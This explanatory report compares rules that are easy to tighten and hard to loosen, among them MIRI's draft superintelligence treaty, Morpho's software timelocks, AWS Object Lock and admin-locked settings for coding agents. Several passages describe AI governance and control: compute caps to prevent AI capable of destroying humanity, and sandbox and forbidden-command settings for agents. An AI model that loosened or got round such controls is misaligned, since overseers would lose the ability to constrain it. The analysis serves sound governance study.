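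The NRC expects its July proposal to save the industry and the agency a total of $1.86 billion, or about $802 million after discounting future savings at 7% a year. These figures cover the whole proposal, including the licensing of new reactors, so they do not show how much the approval rules for existing plants cost.

Several finished rules speed up approval without changing which plant changes need it. Since 29 April 2026, many requests to amend emergency, security and quality requirements have not needed an environmental assessment, according to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026). That reform began before Trump's order. The new hearing rules set strict deadlines for cases announced on or after 3 December. The NRC dropped a plan to make opponents argue the merits of their objections before learning whether it would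 hear them. That plan would have made it harder for local groups to contest a change that weakens safety.

Outside experts may also review fewer of these requests. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a panel of independent specialists created in 1957. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule that would remove the regulations' provision for referring licence amendments to the committee, though the commissioners could still ask for its advice. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless it attracts significant criticism by 17 December.

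These changes leave more of the work to the NRC's staff, which is losing experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, maintains the new rules will preserve strong safety margins. Judi Greenwald, who leads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors, supports many of the proposals but wants firmer guardrails. In the *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, she also asks the NRC to publish its commissioners' votes and the drafts that staff send them, so that outsiders can see who decided to loosen a rule and what the agency's experts had advised.

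## A draft treaty on superintelligence: unanimity for the text, majority for the numbers

President Trump could order the NRC to rewrite its regulations because one government controls them. Changing a treaty takes several governments, and its drafters have to decide how many. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would ban it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would also cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. Every party would have to accept a change to the main text, but a majority of a 15-member council could change the cap.

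The draft caps training runs at 10^24 floating-point operations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Governments must report planned runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 operations need no approval. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the leading ones in August 2025, took about three times as much computing power as the cap allows. MIRI calls its numbers guesses and the whole draft a "starting point, not an ending point".

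### Who can change what

Under MIRI's *Article XIV*, any party can propose an amendment, but the parties formally consider it only if at least a third of them support doing so. All parties must then accept it, with no negative votes. If the agency's Executive Council recommends the amendment, however, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Slow or indifferent governments therefore can't hold up a change the Council recommends, but any one party can still block it.

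MIRI's *Article III* makes other changes much easier. The agency's technical staff, led by a Director-General, propose changes to the cap and other technical definitions. The Council tries to reach consensus and votes if it has not done so after 24 hours.

| Change | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Main text, including the voting rules | Every party, or no rejection within 90 days if the Council recommends the change |
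| Exemption from the cap for one type of training | Two thirds of the Council, if the Director-General considers the activity safe |
| The cap itself and other technical definitions | A majority of the Council |
| Urgent change to the cap where inaction poses a security risk | The Director-General alone, for 30 days |

### Six votes out of fifteen

The Council can meet if two thirds of its 15 members attend, which is ten. A majority of ten is six, so six members, or 40% of the Council, can raise or lower the cap for every country in the treaty.

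The number of votes needed could fall further, because the draft counts only members "present and voting". If three of the ten abstained, four votes would be enough. But MIRI's commentary refers to "a simple majority of Executive Council members", which could mean eight votes out of 15. Negotiators would have to choose between the two rules.

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have guaranteed seats on the treaty's Council, but no vetoes. Six smaller countries could therefore raise the cap by six votes to four, with both the United States and China opposed. The parties elect five of the other ten members each year, so a third of the Council can change annually.

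The attendance rule can also let a minority block a change by staying away. If nine members want to raise the cap and six do not, the six lose if they attend. If they stay away, the nine are too few to hold a meeting. But six members can block an urgently needed reduction in the same way.

The Director-General might be a bigger obstacle to a bad change. The draft authorizes the technical staff to propose a new cap but does not expressly authorize the Council to do so. If the Director-General refused to propose an increase, the Council would need a two-thirds majority to dismiss them, which means at least seven votes.

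Exempting a single project is harder than raising the cap for everyone, because an exemption needs two thirds of the votes and a higher cap needs only a majority. If supporters of a large medical model won six votes out of ten, they could not exempt it, but they could raise the cap enough to allow it and every other project of that size.

The obvious use of the Director-General's emergency power is to lower the cap after someone discovers a much more efficient way to train models. But a Director-General could also raise it, for example because the parties seemed to need a stronger model to defend themselves against a country outside the treaty. A data centre with about 7,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed, could then complete a training run ten times larger than the original cap in 30 days, and the model would still exist after the permission expired. A temporary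 reduction, by contrast, only delays some work. Drafters could remove the danger of a temporary increase by letting the Director-General act alone to lower the cap but not to raise it.

### Whether unanimity protects the right part

MIRI explains that it made the treaty hard to amend in order to protect it from short-term pressure to "relax thresholds or weaken provisions". But the amendment rule does not cover the thresholds. The Council could raise the cap a thousandfold, to 10^27 operations, and leave the ban on superintelligence untouched. A developer planning next month's training run would care much more about the cap than the ban, so the strictest protection applies to the part that matters least from day to day.

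Opponents of such an increase would have one good argument, that it needs an amendment. The draft requires one for "fundamental revisions to the purposes" of its articles, and they could say that a cap of 10^27 defeats the purpose of having a cap. However, the Council also adjudicates disputes about the treaty, so the members who had just raised the cap might rule on whether the increase was allowed.

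The unanimity rule still prevents a majority from abolishing the agency or rewriting the voting rules, so nobody can use the two-step evasion that worked in Hungary. But it also protects the weak rule for the cap. Even if almost every party wanted to require twelve votes to raise the cap, a single country could block the change.

MIRI has a good reason not to require unanimity for the cap, because the Council may need to lower it often. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations two years from now would match one that needs 9 × 10^24 today. The Council would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^23 to keep the protection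 it started with. The treaty also restricts research on algorithms, but MIRI expects that some progress may continue. If lowering the cap required unanimity, one country could block the change while better algorithms weakened the protection.

An asymmetric amendment rule could deal with both problems, for example by requiring a simple majority to lower the cap and twelve votes to raise it. It would be easy to tell which vote a change needs, since anyone can see whether a number has gone up. MIRI suggests that negotiators could set different procedures for different definitions, depending on how much each matters and how quickly technology might make it outdated, but it doesn't suggest different procedures for raising and lowering the same number. It also worries that "overzealous actors" could impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit, which is a reason not to make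 tightening too easy.

For the main text, MIRI cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has never been amended. Its parties have instead adapted it through review conferences every five years. MIRI's draft provides for a conference every three years because AI changes quickly, but the conference could not override a country that rejected an amendment.

### The Montreal Protocol as a precedent

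The 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also makes its numbers easier to change than its text. Parties do not have to ratify anything new to adjust the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They must base adjustments on scientific assessments, give six months' notice and make every effort to reach consensus. If they cannot reach consensus, two thirds of the parties present and voting can decide.

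Originally, those two thirds also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The 1990 London Amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties. Either group can therefore block an adjustment. An adopted adjustment binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, according to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

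Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments used both procedures at the London meeting. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) took effect in March 1991, a little over eight months after the meeting, while the amendment did not take effect until August 1992.

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Six of the seven mainly tightened the controls. The London adjustments turned a planned 50% cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals into a complete phase-out by 2000. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in 1995 governments tightened the limit on HCFCs, a group of substitute chemicals, by lowering a figure in its formula from 3.1 to 2.8. The exception was in 2018, when governments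 allowed a few more uses of HCFCs, such as servicing existing fire-protection equipment.

The 1987 text made the planned 50% cut harder to cancel than to deepen. The cut would apply automatically unless two thirds of the parties present and voting, accounting for at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Tightening the limits further required the same two-thirds vote, but those parties needed to account for only half of total consumption.

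This record supports MIRI's decision to let a majority bind everyone on technical limits, but it provides less support for letting a majority as small as six council members do so. Companies found substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, so tighter limits became cheaper over time. A cap on AI training would probably become more expensive as the models it ruled out became more valuable, which would create pressure to raise it. The parties also had to seek consensus before voting, so the adjustments are weak evidence of what a narrow majority would have done alone.

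Negotiators of an AI treaty could copy the 1987 rule more closely. They could schedule regular reductions in the cap to offset better algorithms, and allow a reduction to be cancelled only with two thirds of the votes and the support of countries holding two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Any country with more than a third of that capacity could then keep the schedule in place by itself.

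### A council of two

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, published a fuller version in November 2025. It replaces the 15-member Council with one that initially has only the United States and China as members. The Council can admit other countries. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* keeps the November rules but says that the Council may "perhaps ultimately" consist of just the original two.

| Rule | First draft | November 2025 version |
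|---|---|---|
| Amending the main text | Every party | Every Council member |
| Changing the cap | Majority of the Council | Technical staff, unless a Council member vetoes the change |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority of the Council | Every Council member |
| Exempting a type of training | Two thirds of the Council | Technical staff, unless a Council member vetoes the exemption |
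| Leaving the treaty | 12 months' notice | 12 months' notice |

The United States and China could each veto a higher cap, even if every other party wanted one. Each could also veto a lower cap, an exemption for medical AI or any amendment, and could refuse to appoint a Director-General. Because the Council also approves short-notice inspections of suspicious sites by consensus, each could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres. Both countries would keep running their own intelligence operations, which would reduce this danger but not remove it.

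Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve, in writing, each training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before it could start anywhere in the coalition.

Scher and colleagues argue that this structure reflects the two countries' lead in AI and that a treaty with fewer decision-makers can adapt faster. They also say that requiring consensus makes the treaty resilient to short-term pressure. That holds if only one of the two countries wants to weaken it, but if both do, they can raise the cap or rewrite the entire text, and the other parties can only make recommendations. The first draft gave every party a veto over the text but none over the cap, while the later version gives only these two countries a veto over either.

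Because the vetoes apply to cuts as well as increases, they can also preserve a cap that no longer works. Suppose a new training method lets developers train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, and the Director-General cuts the cap to 10^23. If the United States refuses to approve the cut, the cap returns to 10^24 within 30 days. Developers could then build much more capable models under that cap than they could before the new method.

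### Leaving instead of winning the vote

A country that cannot get the treaty changed can leave it. All versions let a party withdraw with 12 months' notice if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause with 90 days' notice.

MIRI tries to make leaving unattractive. During the 12 months, the departing country must help the others verify that it won't be able to build dangerous AI. It must hand over or disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. After it leaves, other countries may still act against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. They could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, carry out cyberattacks or military strikes on its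 data centres.

These terms would probably deter a small country more than a nuclear power. MIRI acknowledges that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. If the United States announced its withdrawal and then kept its chips, the other parties would have to accept this or confront it. China might also start racing as soon as it received the notice. One party's departure can undo an agreement. The United States withdrew from a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits either.

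The threat to leave therefore weakens the unanimity rule even if nobody carries it out. If China wanted a higher cap and the United States did not, China could threaten to leave unless the United States accepted a modest increase. The United States might agree in order to save the rest of the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger barriers for parties worried about withdrawal. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently shut down its data centres, or chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. These measures would make a veto much harder to escape, but governments might refuse to sign a treaty that gave a rival this power.

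### How the halt would end

MIRI's first draft contains no plan for resuming AI development. MIRI argues that countries can agree to stop a race without agreeing on what should follow, and that trying to settle both would make a deal harder. The November version suggests possible conditions for lifting the restrictions: a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop superintelligence. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which announced the report, warns that this "could mean decades".

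Some AI safety researchers who would rather slow and supervise development than halt it object that the treaty has no real exit plan. They think alignment research goes faster when researchers can study capable models and use them as assistants. If they are right, a ban on training such models delays the evidence that would justify ending the ban. They also doubt that governments would stay in the treaty for decades. Defenders reply that the treaty creates a body to assess new evidence, and that future officials will know more than today's drafters about what to require. That body could also approve larger experiments for safety research in the meantime.

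The voting rules make the defenders' answer less reassuring. In the first draft, six votes could raise the cap without the evidence MIRI wants. In the November version, even excellent evidence might not be enough, because the conditions are only suggestions and neither the United States nor China has to consent once researchers meet them. If American companies were better placed to resume development, China could withhold its consent until it had caught up or won concessions elsewhere. Negotiators could write the conditions into the treaty and require independent scientists to certify that they have been met before any vote to raise the cap. Governments that wanted to resume early would then have a reason to influence the choice of scientists.

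## Software locks: tighten at once, loosen after a delay

MIRI's first draft treaty requires the same vote to raise its cap on AI training as to lower it. Morpho, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, uses software to make raising a cap slower than lowering one. Depositors put money into a Morpho vault, and the vault's managers lend it out in several markets. Each market has a supply cap, the most the vault may lend there, which limits what depositors can lose if that market fails. The managers can lower a cap immediately. To raise one, they must wait out a delay, during which a guardian can cancel the increase.

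### The rule as code

Morpho has released two versions of its vaults, and the first has the simpler rule. In that version, an owner appoints the others and sets the delay, a curator sets the caps, and a guardian can cancel pending changes, according to Morpho's *Roles & Capabilities*. The owner can leave the delay at zero while setting up the vault. After that, any new delay must be between one day and two weeks, according to Morpho's *Timelock*. The pseudocode below simplifies one such vault's contract code, which is public on Etherscan's *Steakhouse WBTC (steakWBTC)*.

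```
request_cap(new):
    if new < cap:    cap = new                             # tighter: at once
    else:            pending_cap = (new, now + delay)      # looser: wait

request_delay(new):
    if new > delay:  delay = new                           # tighter: at once
    else:            pending_delay = (new, now + delay)    # looser: wait

accept(change):      apply it if its date has come         # anyone
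cancel(change):      delete it before anyone accepts it    # guardian
```

The second function protects the delay itself. Without the function's last line, the owner could cut the delay to one day and then raise the cap, the same two-step evasion that worked in Hungary.

The program sets the date for each change when someone requests it. If the owner lengthens the delay on Tuesday, an increase requested on Monday keeps its old date unless the guardian cancels it. The curator must cancel any pending increase in a cap before lowering that cap, and Morpho recommends doing both in a single transaction.

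### Running it with a three-day delay

Morpho lists a vault on its website only if the vault's delay is at least 72 hours. Suppose a vault has a 72-hour delay and a $10 million cap in one market, and its managers want to raise the cap to $50 million. They can ask for the increase directly or try to shorten the delay first.

| Time | Direct request | Shortening the delay first |
|---|---|---|
| Monday noon | Curator requests the higher cap | Owner requests a one-day delay |
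| Thursday noon | The cap can rise | The delay can fall; curator requests the higher cap |
| Friday noon | | The cap can rise |

Shortening the delay first makes the increase a day slower. If the old delay is D days and the new one is d, the two steps take D + d days, while a direct request takes D. The shorter delay helps the managers only with later increases, which take one day each. The guardian also gets two chances to object, one before Thursday and one before Friday.

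A longer delay takes effect immediately, so an owner who mistakenly enters 14 days instead of 4 must wait 14 days to correct it. The two-week maximum keeps the wait short, and the managers can still lower caps in the meantime.

The second version of the vaults gives each kind of change its own delay, with no two-week maximum. According to a guide hosted by Mintlify, a very long delay can permanently disable a function. This may be why managers of these vaults usually have to wait before lengthening a delay as well as before shortening one. In a live vault shown on Morpho's *Timelocks* page, raising a cap takes three days, as does shortening that delay, but lengthening it takes seven. This delay is therefore harder to strengthen than to weaken, the reverse of the first version. That probably matters little in an emergency, because managers can still cut the caps at once.

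### Whether the guardian can act in time

In the first version, the guardian can cancel a higher cap, a shorter delay or its own replacement. Morpho warns that a malicious guardian could disrupt the vault, since the guardian could cancel every attempt to replace it. The second version replaces the guardian with "sentinels", who can cancel any pending change the curator has submitted and can also lower caps. The owner appoints and removes sentinels, apparently without a delay. This lets the owner dismiss an obstructive sentinel quickly, but it also makes sentinels less independent.

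Steakhouse, a firm that manages Morpho vaults, had just launched a vault whose depositors controlled its guardian by voting. To test the guardian, Steakhouse requested a change that would have removed it. Only one depositor voted, but that depositor's 50,000 vault shares were enough to cancel the change because Steakhouse had set the threshold at 10,000. A low threshold makes a veto possible when few people are paying attention, but it also lets one depositor block a useful change.

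The drill also showed that the vault's one-day delay was too short. The vote took a day, and anyone could then challenge the result for another day, so the depositors' veto would have arrived too late if someone had accepted the change as soon as the delay ended. Steakhouse then lengthened the delay to seven days and gave up its control over the guardian. The voting site had also failed to show depositors what they were voting on, and its developers fixed the most serious faults.

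Depositors who dislike a change can also withdraw their money before it takes effect. People who might be harmed by an AI model can't withdraw in this way, so a delay before an AI company loosens its rules would protect them only if a regulator, a trustee or public criticism could stop the change in time.

### A lock with no key

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a stricter lock for files. Companies use it for records that regulators require them to keep and for backups that an attacker might try to destroy. In "compliance mode", a customer sets a date before which nobody can delete or overwrite a file. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that customers can move this date later but never earlier. The ban applies even to the root user, the login with full control of the account. The customer can't shorten the lock by waiting out a delay or getting a guardian's permission.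 AWS also offers a "governance mode", in which users with special permission can lift the lock.

S3 Object Lock can lock files for up to 100 years. If an employee locks a large set of files for seven years instead of the intended seven days, the company must pay to store them for about 2,550 extra days unless it closes its whole AWS account. Keinan (2025), in *The risks of S3 Object Lock*, warns that moving everything to a new account can take weeks or even months.

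One customer made a similar mistake with AWS's lock for backups. In AWS re:Post's *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*, the customer explains that they accidentally put a backup marked "forever" into a locked store meant to keep backups for six days. The experts who replied said that once the lock had become permanent, only closing the account would remove the backup. AWS says it suspends a closed account for 90 days and then deletes its backups despite the lock. Closing the account is therefore a failsafe, but it is so drastic that few customers would do it just for convenience, and it destroys all their other backups in the account too.

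AWS tries to prevent such mistakes before a lock becomes irreversible. Customers can set minimum and maximum periods, and they can test their settings in governance mode first. They can also remove the permanent lock on backups during a cooling-off period of at least 72 hours, after which neither they nor AWS can remove it.

AWS therefore puts a waiting period before a tightening, whereas Morpho's first version puts it before a loosening. Both designs make sense, because an AWS customer cannot undo a permanent lock, but Morpho's managers can raise a cap again if they lowered it by mistake. An AI company that wanted to make a safety rule permanent would, like an AWS customer, have reason to test it first.

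### Numbers, lists and judgements

A Morpho vault's program can classify a change by comparing two numbers, without a Speaker or court, because its designers decided in advance that a higher cap means more risk.

That answer can be wrong. If the curator lowers the cap on the vault's safest market, the managers may move the money into riskier markets that still have room under their caps, but Morpho's program would treat the change as a tightening. The forced removal of a broken market is even harder to classify, because it ends the vault's exposure to that market but also writes off the money lent there. Morpho's designers made such removals wait out the delay, even though a broken market can disable many of the vault's functions in the meantime.

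A program can also check whether a change to some lists tightens or loosens a rule. If a company lists the commands its AI systems are forbidden to run, adding a command tightens the rule and deleting one loosens it. But if someone replaces one command with another, the old and new lists each contain a command the other lacks, so the program needs a default, such as Zhu's rule of counting mixed changes as weakenings.

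A program has nothing to compare when a gate depends on a judgement. Suppose the invented AI company's charter requires "adequate safeguards" before a release, and a director proposes to require "appropriate safeguards" instead. A program can detect the change in wording, but not whether the new standard is weaker. Even if the wording stays the same, somebody has to decide whether new safeguards are adequate, which depends on what attackers can do and how much harm a failure would cause. A language model could produce an assessment, as Zhu's coders did, but somebody would have to write its instructions, and the assessment could still be wrong.

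Replacing the judgement with a number helps only if what the number measures stays the same. The charter could forbid releasing any model that completes more than 10% of a set of hacking tasks. Raising the limit to 20% would weaken the rule, but so could choosing harder tasks and leaving the limit at 10%. Anthropic narrowed what had to double in its threshold for automated AI research, and a program that compared only the numbers would have missed the change.

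The charter could therefore protect the set of tasks as well as the limit. The company might run the old and new tasks on the same models and require the new test to block every model that the old one blocked. This would catch obvious weakening but couldn't prove that the new test would be as strict with future models.

### Settings that govern AI agents

AI developers already use some of these comparisons in the settings for coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. In OpenAI's agent, Codex, a company's administrator can set requirements that employees cannot override, including rules about which commands the agent may run. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains that these rules can forbid a command or make the agent ask first, but cannot allow one outright. Codex combines them with the employee's own rules and applies the strictest, so an employee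 can add bans but cannot lift the administrator's.

Codex handles written policies differently. An administrator can describe in ordinary language which actions an automatic reviewer should treat as risky, and this description overrides the employee's, even if the employee's is stricter. Codex selects the description based on who wrote it and doesn't check which one is safer.

OpenAI (2026) uses the same controls on its own staff. For example, it requires Codex to work inside a sandbox, which limits where the agent can write files and whether it can reach the internet. These requirements bind employees but not administrators, who can tighten or loosen them with immediate effect. A company that wanted to make it harder for administrators to loosen the requirements than to tighten them would have to add its own rule, perhaps by requiring a second person to approve any loosening.

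Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also puts the administrator's settings above the developer's, except that the developer's value prevails for a few settings if it is stricter. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* gives the example of a tool that either of them can switch off, after which the other cannot switch it back on. An administrator can also have Claude Code combine policies from several sources within the company, and then "locks take the strictest value". But Claude Code also combines the sources' lists of permitted actions, which can make the overall policy looser. Anthropic therefore advises companies to combine sources only if administrators control all the lower-ranked ones.

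Some of the administrator's changes also need the developer's consent. If an administrator uses Anthropic's servers to add a command that runs automatically on developers' machines, the change normally doesn't take effect until each developer accepts it in an interactive session. The kind of setting determines whether consent is needed, regardless of whether the change makes the agent safer.

Open-source projects can require extra reviewers for changes that software cannot classify. SafeAI, one such project, lets a single maintainer (a person who looks after the code) approve a routine change. Changes to sensitive parts, such as the handling of passwords and other credentials, need two approvals, including one from a maintainer responsible for security. Changing the project's governance rules requires a review period of at least seven days and a two-thirds majority of active maintainers.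 With six active maintainers, it would take four votes either to abolish the second approval or to require a third, because the rule treats weakening and strengthening the same.

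## What a high bar costs: voting arithmetic and the historical record

A two-thirds rule like SafeAI's can block good changes as well as bad ones. How often it blocks each kind depends on how many votes it requires and how well the voters judge each proposal. A small model illustrates the trade-off.

### Seven directors and two kinds of weakening

Suppose the seven directors of the invented AI company vote independently on proposals to weaken their testing rule. Some proposals are harmful, because the test still catches real dangers. Others are justified, because the test no longer works or a better one exists. The directors can't always tell which is which, so each supports a harmful weakening with probability 0.4 and a justified one with probability 0.8.

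A harmful proposal has a 1.72% chance of winning exactly six votes (7 × 0.4⁶ × 0.6) and a 0.16% chance of winning all seven (0.4⁷), so it passes under a six-vote rule 1.9% of the time. The same calculation gives the rest of the table. The last column assumes that the board votes on equal numbers of each kind of proposal.

| Votes needed | Harmful weakening passes | Justified weakening passes | Cheapest rule if a harmful weakening costs |
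|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 97% | Less than 0.6 times as much as blocking a justified one |
| 5 | 9.6% | 85% | 0.6 to 3.6 times as much |
| 6 | 1.9% | 58% | 3.6 to 21 times as much |
| 7 | 0.16% | 21% | More than 21 times as much |

Out of 100 harmful and 100 justified proposals to weaken a rule, requiring seven votes instead of six stops 1.7 more of the harmful ones and blocks 37 more of the justified ones. Unanimity is therefore worth requiring only if each harmful weakening does more than about 21 times as much harm as each justified one that the board fails to make.

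A harmful weakening that led to a catastrophe could easily do more damage than that. But the harm from blocking a justified weakening varies too. It is small if the old test only wastes a month, but if the test misses the most dangerous capability and one director blocks its replacement, the rule may cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

The mix of proposals matters as much as the harm from each kind of mistake. The break-even ratio for unanimity rises from 21 to 192 if the board sees nine justified weakenings for every harmful one, and falls to about 2.4 if it sees nine harmful ones for every justified one. A company whose directors propose weakenings mainly before launches therefore has more reason for a high bar than one whose engineers propose them after finding faults in the tests.

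In the model, asymmetry also makes harmful tightenings harder to repeal. Suppose tightening takes four votes and loosening takes six, and each director supports a harmful tightening with probability 0.4. About 29 in every 100 such proposals pass. Repealing one is a justified weakening, which fails 42% of the time under the six-vote rule, so about 12 of those 29 remain after the first attempt at repeal. If repeal took only four votes, about one would remain.

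### Colleagues under the same pressure

The low figures for harmful weakenings depend on the directors voting independently. In practice they read the same forecasts, face the same launch date and may own the same shares. If all seven always voted alike, a harmful weakening would pass 40% of the time whether the charter required four votes or seven.

In a less extreme, more realistic case, a launch is imminent for half of the harmful proposals, and each director supports those weakenings with probability 0.7. Nothing is urgent for the other half, and the probability is 0.1. The average is still 0.4, but the results change a great deal.

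| Votes needed | Harmful weakening passes, independent directors | Harmful weakening passes, shared pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 44% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 32% |
| 6 | 1.9% | 16% |
| 7 | 0.16% | 4.1% |

Raising the bar from four votes to six cuts the number of harmful weakenings by a factor of 15 if directors vote independently, but by less than a factor of three if they are under shared pressure. A drafter who calculated the protection from the directors' average behaviour would think the six-vote rule almost nine times safer than it is.

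Shared pressure also strengthens the case for unanimity. More of the harmful proposals now win exactly six votes, so requiring a seventh stops more of them. If the directors still judge justified proposals independently, the seventh vote blocks as many of those as before, and unanimity does the least expected harm once a harmful weakening is about three times as bad as blocking a justified one.

Requiring the consent of an outsider who doesn't feel the pressure can work better than requiring the votes of two more directors. Suppose a weakening needs the votes of five directors and the consent of an independent trustee, who supports harmful weakenings 10% of the time and justified ones 80% of the time. Under shared pressure, 3.2% of harmful weakenings pass, slightly fewer than under unanimity, and 68% of justified ones pass, compared with 21% under unanimity. The advantage depends on the trustee's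 judgement. If the trustee supported harmful weakenings 40% of the time, 13% of them would pass.

### What the economists add

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in 1962, in a chapter available on Econlib as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They ask which voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing what the group will decide. Their answer is the rule that minimises the sum of two expected costs. External costs come from decisions that others impose, and they fall as more people must agree, reaching zero when everyone must. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the number who must agree.

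Reaching a decision takes much more time and effort as the required vote nears unanimity, because people start to bargain. If a proposal needs votes from four of seven directors and one supporter demands a favour, the others can look for a different fourth vote. If it needs all seven, they can't replace anyone, and Buchanan and Tullock expect the most stubborn directors to win the largest rewards.

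The model leaves out bargaining among the seven directors, so it probably understates this drawback of unanimity. A director who privately agrees that the test is useless might still demand a bigger research budget in return for a vote. Bargaining can also defeat the protection unanimity provides, because if one sincere opponent is blocking a profitable launch, the other six have a strong reason to offer that person something.

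Buchanan and Tullock think people will accept something close to unanimity where a collective decision could badly damage them, and a lower bar for ordinary public services. Their example of a damaging decision comes from local planning, where a zoning board may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it lets one owner use land in a new way.

In the zoning case, the neighbours who bear the damage also hold the votes, but people who might be harmed by a dangerous AI model have no seats on its developer's board. By the same argument, directors who weighed only the consequences for themselves would set the bar for amending the company's safety rules too low, which is a reason for someone outside the company to set it.

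A good threshold helps only as long as the members don't vote to replace it. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) examines which voting rules are "self-stable", meaning that no alternative would get enough votes under the existing rule to replace it. In the paper's model, people know how likely they are to support a future change, but not whether they will. Those who expect to want change more often than their colleagues prefer a lower threshold.

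In one of their examples, ten voters use the same threshold for ordinary decisions and for changing the threshold itself. Six of them support almost every change and would most like a threshold of four votes, while the other four oppose almost every change and would most like eight. If the threshold is a simple majority of six, it doesn't last, because the six can vote to lower it. A threshold of eight lasts because the six would need two more votes to repeal it.

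Many organisations use a majority for ordinary business and a supermajority for rule changes. This is safer, but it can still fail. In another of Barbera and Jackson's examples, 11 of 16 voters nearly always want change and would like a threshold below a majority for ordinary business. Eleven is just over two thirds of 16, so they can lower the threshold even if amendments need a two-thirds vote. Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary business survives in every society they model if changing that rule takes unanimity.

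They also describe a real case in which a high threshold failed because a simple majority could change it. California used to require two thirds of voters to approve certain school bonds and taxes. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered that requirement to 55%. It passed with 53.4% of the vote, which would have been too little to approve a school bond under either threshold.

This suggests that the invented company's charter could require six votes to drop the test and all seven to change the six-vote rule. Requiring unanimity would do less damage for the six-vote rule than for the test, because the board will often discover faults in a test but should seldom discover that six was the wrong number. Barbera and Jackson caution that they explain which rules last, not which are good. They also assume that voters form their preferences independently, the same assumption that made high thresholds look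 so safe in the first table.

### One state against twelve

The first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, took effect in 1781. Amending it required the approval of Congress and all 13 state legislatures. Congress could not tax, so it asked the states for money to pay the debts from the war against Britain, and they often failed to send it.

In 1781 Congress proposed an amendment that would let it collect a 5% duty on imports. Nearly every other state had agreed when Rhode Island refused in 1782, and Virginia then withdrew its consent. Congress tried again in 1783 with a milder version that would expire after 25 years. By 1786 New York was the remaining obstacle, because it would accept the duty only on terms that Congress rejected. James Madison later complained that a majority in a state with one sixtieth of the population had defeated the first proposal.

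Even if each of the 13 states had a 95% chance of approving an amendment proposed by Congress, and they decided independently, all 13 would approve it only 51% of the time. At least nine would approve it 99.97% of the time. Unanimous approval becomes less likely as the number of members grows, which matters for the unanimity rule in MIRI's first draft treaty. If 100 governments were each 99% likely to accept an amendment, also independently, all of them would accept it only 37% of the time.

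According to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, the Articles of Confederation were never amended. In 1787 the states sent delegates to Philadelphia to revise them, but the delegates wrote a new constitution instead, which would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it. Rhode Island sent nobody to Philadelphia and didn't ratify until 1790, more than a year after the new government began work.

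The unanimity rule protected the states' control over taxation for several years, but then led delegates to replace the Articles of Confederation entirely. If 11 states could have approved a limited import duty, more of the old system might have lasted longer. The Articles had other serious faults, such as the lack of a way to make states obey, so they might have collapsed anyway. But Congress and the states had twice tried to amend them lawfully before the delegates bypassed the unanimity rule.

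### Whether formal difficulty predicts change

Lutz (1994), in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, examined every amendment to the constitutions of the 50 American states since 1776, then checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. He found that how often a constitution was amended depended on its length and on how hard it was to amend. Longer constitutions are amended more often because they contain more details that can become outdated. For the same reason, a safety policy full of exact test procedures will probably need more corrections than one that states a few principles.

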